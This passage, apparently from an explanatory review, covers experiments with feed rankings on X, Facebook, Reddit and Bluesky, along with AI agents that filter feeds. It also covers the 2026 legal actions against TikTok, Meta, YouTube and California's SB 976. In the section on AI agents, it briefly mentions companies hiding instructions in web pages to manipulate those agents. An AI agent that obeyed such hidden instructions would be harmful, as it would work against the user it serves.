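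The effect is so small that the earlier study of like-minded sources on Facebook could have missed it, and it could also be a fluke. The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankings had no effect and the ten tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one result passed the usual 5% threshold. All five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, which makes a fluke less likely. But only 3,739 people answered the final survey, and 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

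The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy with the other side or support for political violence. They also found no effect on knowledge of the news, even among users who got extra news.

### Whether engagement suffered

The paper's subtitle says the rankings reduced polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". That is true of X, where people spent 0.32 minutes more a day, but they spent 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit. If the effects add up, someone who used all three sites would spend about 15 seconds less a day on them.

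A user would never notice spending 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook, but the company might. For someone who spends half an hour a day there, that is about 1.2% of their time, over three times the gain in viewing hours from two months of updates at Netflix. Facebook would lose something it values, but far less than the 30% lost in the simulation that penalised rankers for changing people's tastes.

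Stray and colleagues conclude from the X result that platforms haven't always found the best available trade-off between what is good for society and what is good for business. They may be right, but people may also spend longer on a site because they have to scroll further to find something they like. There is some evidence that these feeds were less pleasant to use. Users' experiences got worse by 0.038 standard deviations on questions such as whether they had recently learned something useful or seen something that affected them negatively. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of this decline, perhaps because they replaced posts from accounts people followed with posts from strangers.

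The ranking that moved bridging posts up and toxic ones down looks like the best candidate for a platform to adopt. It reduced polarisation without clearly worsening people's experience. The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform applied such a ranking to everyone, because their extension didn't work on phones and writers would have a reason to post more constructively. But writers might instead learn to post whatever the software scores as compassionate, much as people on X learned to write posts that attract replies.

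A platform that did this would be deliberately steering its users' feelings about politics. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that this raises serious ethical questions. Their participants had agreed to take part, and a company could similarly respect its users' autonomy by telling them what the ranking is for and letting them turn it off.

### A week with fewer hostile posts

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that used a browser extension to change the ranking on X. It lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The researchers left everyone's feed alone for the first three days, then spent the next seven changing how many hostile political posts some participants saw.

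A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

One group's extension moved these hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them. They then felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party's supporters than a control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Another group saw more of these posts than usual and felt 2.5 degrees cooler than its own control group. Both intervals almost reach zero, but the result is more convincing than either experiment would be alone because the two moved feelings in opposite directions.

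People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling. By the end of the experiment, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in emotions, so the effect was probably brief.

The experiment also showed no significant effect on engagement, but it was too small to rule one out. People shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group. If that difference is real, reposting fell by over a third, which would matter to any social media company.

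Changing the ranking on X for one week had about as large an effect as changing rankings on three platforms for months. The studies measured slightly different things, since Piccardi and colleagues asked only about the other party. Their ranking also removed hostile posts much more thoroughly. Still, the comparison gives little reason to expect the effect to keep growing as long as the ranking runs.

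### Why few people change the default

Many platforms let users change their feeds themselves by hiding topics, muting accounts or switching to chronological order. But only about a quarter of the participants in the X on-off experiment were using the chronological feed when the experiment began.

A chronological feed favors accounts that post often. An account that posts 50 times a day takes up 50 times as much of the feed as one that posts once. Someone who dislikes the usual ranking may try a chronological feed, find it full of posts from the most frequent posters, and switch back.

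Leaving the settings alone can be reasonable. Suppose a woman needs five minutes to find and adjust the right setting, and the better feed then saves her ten seconds of unwanted posts a day. She spends the five minutes today but needs a month to get them back, and she can't know beforehand whether the feed will be better at all. She may also choose a strict setting in the morning and undo it at midnight, when she most needs it.

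Another obstacle is that people find it hard to say what they want, according to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026). On Bluesky, a social network that lets anyone build a feed, users can already choose from tens of thousands. But someone who asks for "funny posts" may not have thought about how much sarcasm they can stand. Popowski and colleagues compare this to a well-known finding in psychology that people think they understand how something works until they have to explain it step by step.

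### A feed built from an interview

Popowski and colleagues built a chatbot that interviews people to help them work out what they want from a feed. It asks what the feed is for, then which topics it should cover, and then what makes a post on those topics good or bad. One person first asked for unbiased, well-sourced news. After the interview, the description of their feed specified news that matters to the United States, in a calm tone, with a little background and a link to the source. It also listed what to avoid, such as rumours presented as fact. Another language model then scored Bluesky posts against the description.

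The researchers tested the interview on 400 Americans. Everyone first wrote a description of a feed without help. Half then had the interview, while the other half wrote a second description with written advice to consider the same points. Each person compared the feeds from their two descriptions without being told which was which.

| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
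|---|---|---|---|
| After an interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| After written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People liked 56% of the posts in feeds based on interviews and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in feeds they had described without help. Written advice made no clear difference, so being asked questions seems to matter more than having a list of things to think about.

The improvement is useful but modest, and over a quarter of those interviewed preferred their first attempt. Each feed showed participants only 20 posts from a fixed collection. The researchers didn't compare the feeds with a real platform's engagement-based ranking, which people would be giving up, or test whether anyone would keep using the new feed at home. They paid participants $11 for about 40 minutes of work, whereas most people adjust their settings without pay.

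### When an AI agent reads the feed first

An AI agent, meaning software that acts on a user's behalf, could adjust a feed according to aims the user chooses. It could read hundreds of posts and pass on only the ten its user would want. The extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was a simple version of this. It filtered feeds on people's own computers without the platforms' help, but the researchers chose its aims.

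In *Who Are We Recommending To?*, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) at the music service Spotify consider how far people can delegate such choices to an AI agent. They present no measurements, but argue that delegation works best when a person can state their preferences in advance, the agent can check the outcome, and little is at stake. For example, an agent can reorder printer paper by itself, or prepare a morning briefing on a chosen subject for someone to read. It is less suited to deciding what they should watch tonight, because it can't verify that they will enjoy it.

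If an AI agent reads the feed for someone, a post at the top no longer gets a bonus from its position, because the person never sees it there. But posts on the agent's shortlist get a new bonus, because a user who trusts the agent may accept whatever it picks. The agent's maker therefore gains some of the power the platform had, and an agent that earned commission on its recommendations would be no improvement on the platform.

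The platform would also have different behaviour to learn from. If it recorded which posts the agent opened, it could no longer rely on a person pausing at a post about a car crash. Advertisers would have little reason to pay for space that only software reads, which gives platforms a motive to block agents. Abdollahpouri and colleagues expect some companies to try to manipulate agents instead, for example by exaggerating their product descriptions or hiding instructions in a web page.

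An agent that works for one person can't solve congestion on a dating app, because only the app can limit how many people see each profile.

### How settled the legal cases are

Several authorities acted against recommendation feeds in 2026, but their decisions carry very different weight.

| Case | Decision | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok in the European Union | Preliminary findings in February, July and November | TikTok can answer before any final decision |
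| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury verdict in March | Both companies appealed in July |
| American states against Meta | Settlement in August | The agreement ended the trial |
| Meta, Google and TikTok against California's law on feeds for minors | A judge twice refused in August to block the law | The dispute over free speech continued in September |

The Digital Services Act and California's law are binding rules, while the decisions in the table are mostly about what such rules mean or whether a company broke them.

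### What European law asks of a recommender

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors behind their recommendations and any options users have to change those factors. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. These duties don't change the default, so they help only people who look for the alternative.

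The largest platforms have other duties that concern the ranking everyone gets. As Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, companies must assess how the design of their recommenders contributes to risks such as harm to users' well-being, then take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce those risks. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

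In February 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's design (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said TikTok had not adequately assessed how these could harm users. A TikTok spokesperson called this account "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July, the Commission added that TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos to other users through its main feed, For You.

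### TikTok's rabbit holes

The November finding, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, deals most directly with ranking. The Commission says that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind TikTok recommends. This can be harmful if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok did not properly assess this risk or do enough to reduce it.

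TikTok's software tries to avoid showing a series of similar videos that are allowed individually but could do harm in large numbers. Isola found that the company's 2025 risk report doesn't state how much repetition the software permits. The report cites the removal of videos that break TikTok's rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges as evidence that the remaining risk is only medium. But removing banned videos doesn't stop someone from seeing five permitted ones about loneliness in a row.

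TikTok could measure this more directly by setting stricter limits on repetition for some randomly chosen users. It could then compare how many similar videos in a row these users and other users get, and how the two groups feel some weeks later.

TikTok told the news service MLex that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that the app gives users direct control over what they see. Dittmer (2026) quotes this reply in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* and describes Amnesty International research in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. Such tests show that the feed can do this, but not how many children it affects.

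The experiments with slanted political videos don't contradict the Commission, because a feed could leave the average user unharmed and still be dangerous for a teenager with an eating disorder. The Commission also doesn't have to prove that TikTok made anybody ill in order to find that the company assessed its risks badly.

Dittmer thinks the law's main weakness is that it starts from companies' own risk reports and sets no clear standard for them to meet, so enforcement is slow. She wants binding design rules, including feeds based on what people say they want. The experiments with stated preferences suggest that people would like such feeds somewhat more, though the interview study shows that just asking people to describe a feed isn't enough.

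### The Los Angeles verdict

A Los Angeles jury decided in March 2026 that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, had settled before the trial.

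An American legal provision called Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on design, including autoplay. Throughout the trial, lawyers for both companies questioned whether the case still conflicted with that protection. YouTube also argued that it isn't a social media platform. The judge refused both companies a new trial in June, and they filed notices of appeal in July.

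The verdict concerned one person and the design of two services, so it is weak evidence of how much harm their ranking does in general. The damages are also trivial for companies of this size. The verdict matters more as a guide to how other juries might decide the thousands of similar lawsuits that are pending.

Meta settled a much larger case in August, agreeing to pay 47 states about $17 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram (Education Week, *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction*, 2026). The settlement ended a trial in Oakland before a verdict on the states' claims.

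### California's law and the free-speech objection

Under California's SB 976, platforms need a parent's verifiable consent to give minors a feed personalised from their past behaviour, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*. The law also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day, and from 2027 companies must assess whether each user is a minor.

Meta, Google and TikTok asked a federal judge, Edward Davila, to block key parts of the law while their case continues. They argued that choosing what to show a teenager is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In 2024, the Supreme Court had held that the amendment protects a platform's decisions about which posts to allow.

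Davila refused on 5 August. He accepted that a ban on posts about self-harm expresses a value judgement, but he considered a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform shows someone cat videos because it predicts they will watch, not because its directors think cats are good. The companies tried again, and Meta said the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that Davila refused again later in August. He has ruled only that the companies are unlikely to win, so he or a higher court could still decide in their favour.

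The judge's mirror comparison describes feeds poorly, because companies such as X also choose how much each predicted reaction counts. He may still be right about the law, because a decision to reward replies isn't obviously a message to the reader.

Under his distinction, a company that ranked posts by how compassionate they were would be making a value judgement, so its feed might get more protection than one that maximises engagement. By the same reasoning, a state could probably restrict engagement-based ranking more easily than require companies to adopt one of the rankings from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

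The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the law on behalf of teenagers instead of companies. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, argues that the law stops young people from receiving other people's posts as recommendations. The mirror comparison doesn't answer this objection, because a teenager may have a right to read those posts even if the ranking expresses nothing. However, the teenager could still search for the posts or follow their authors.

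It is unclear whether the law would help teenagers. With chronological feeds, they would probably spend less time on Facebook and Instagram, as adults did, but they might move to other apps, as some TipTop users did, instead of sleeping more.
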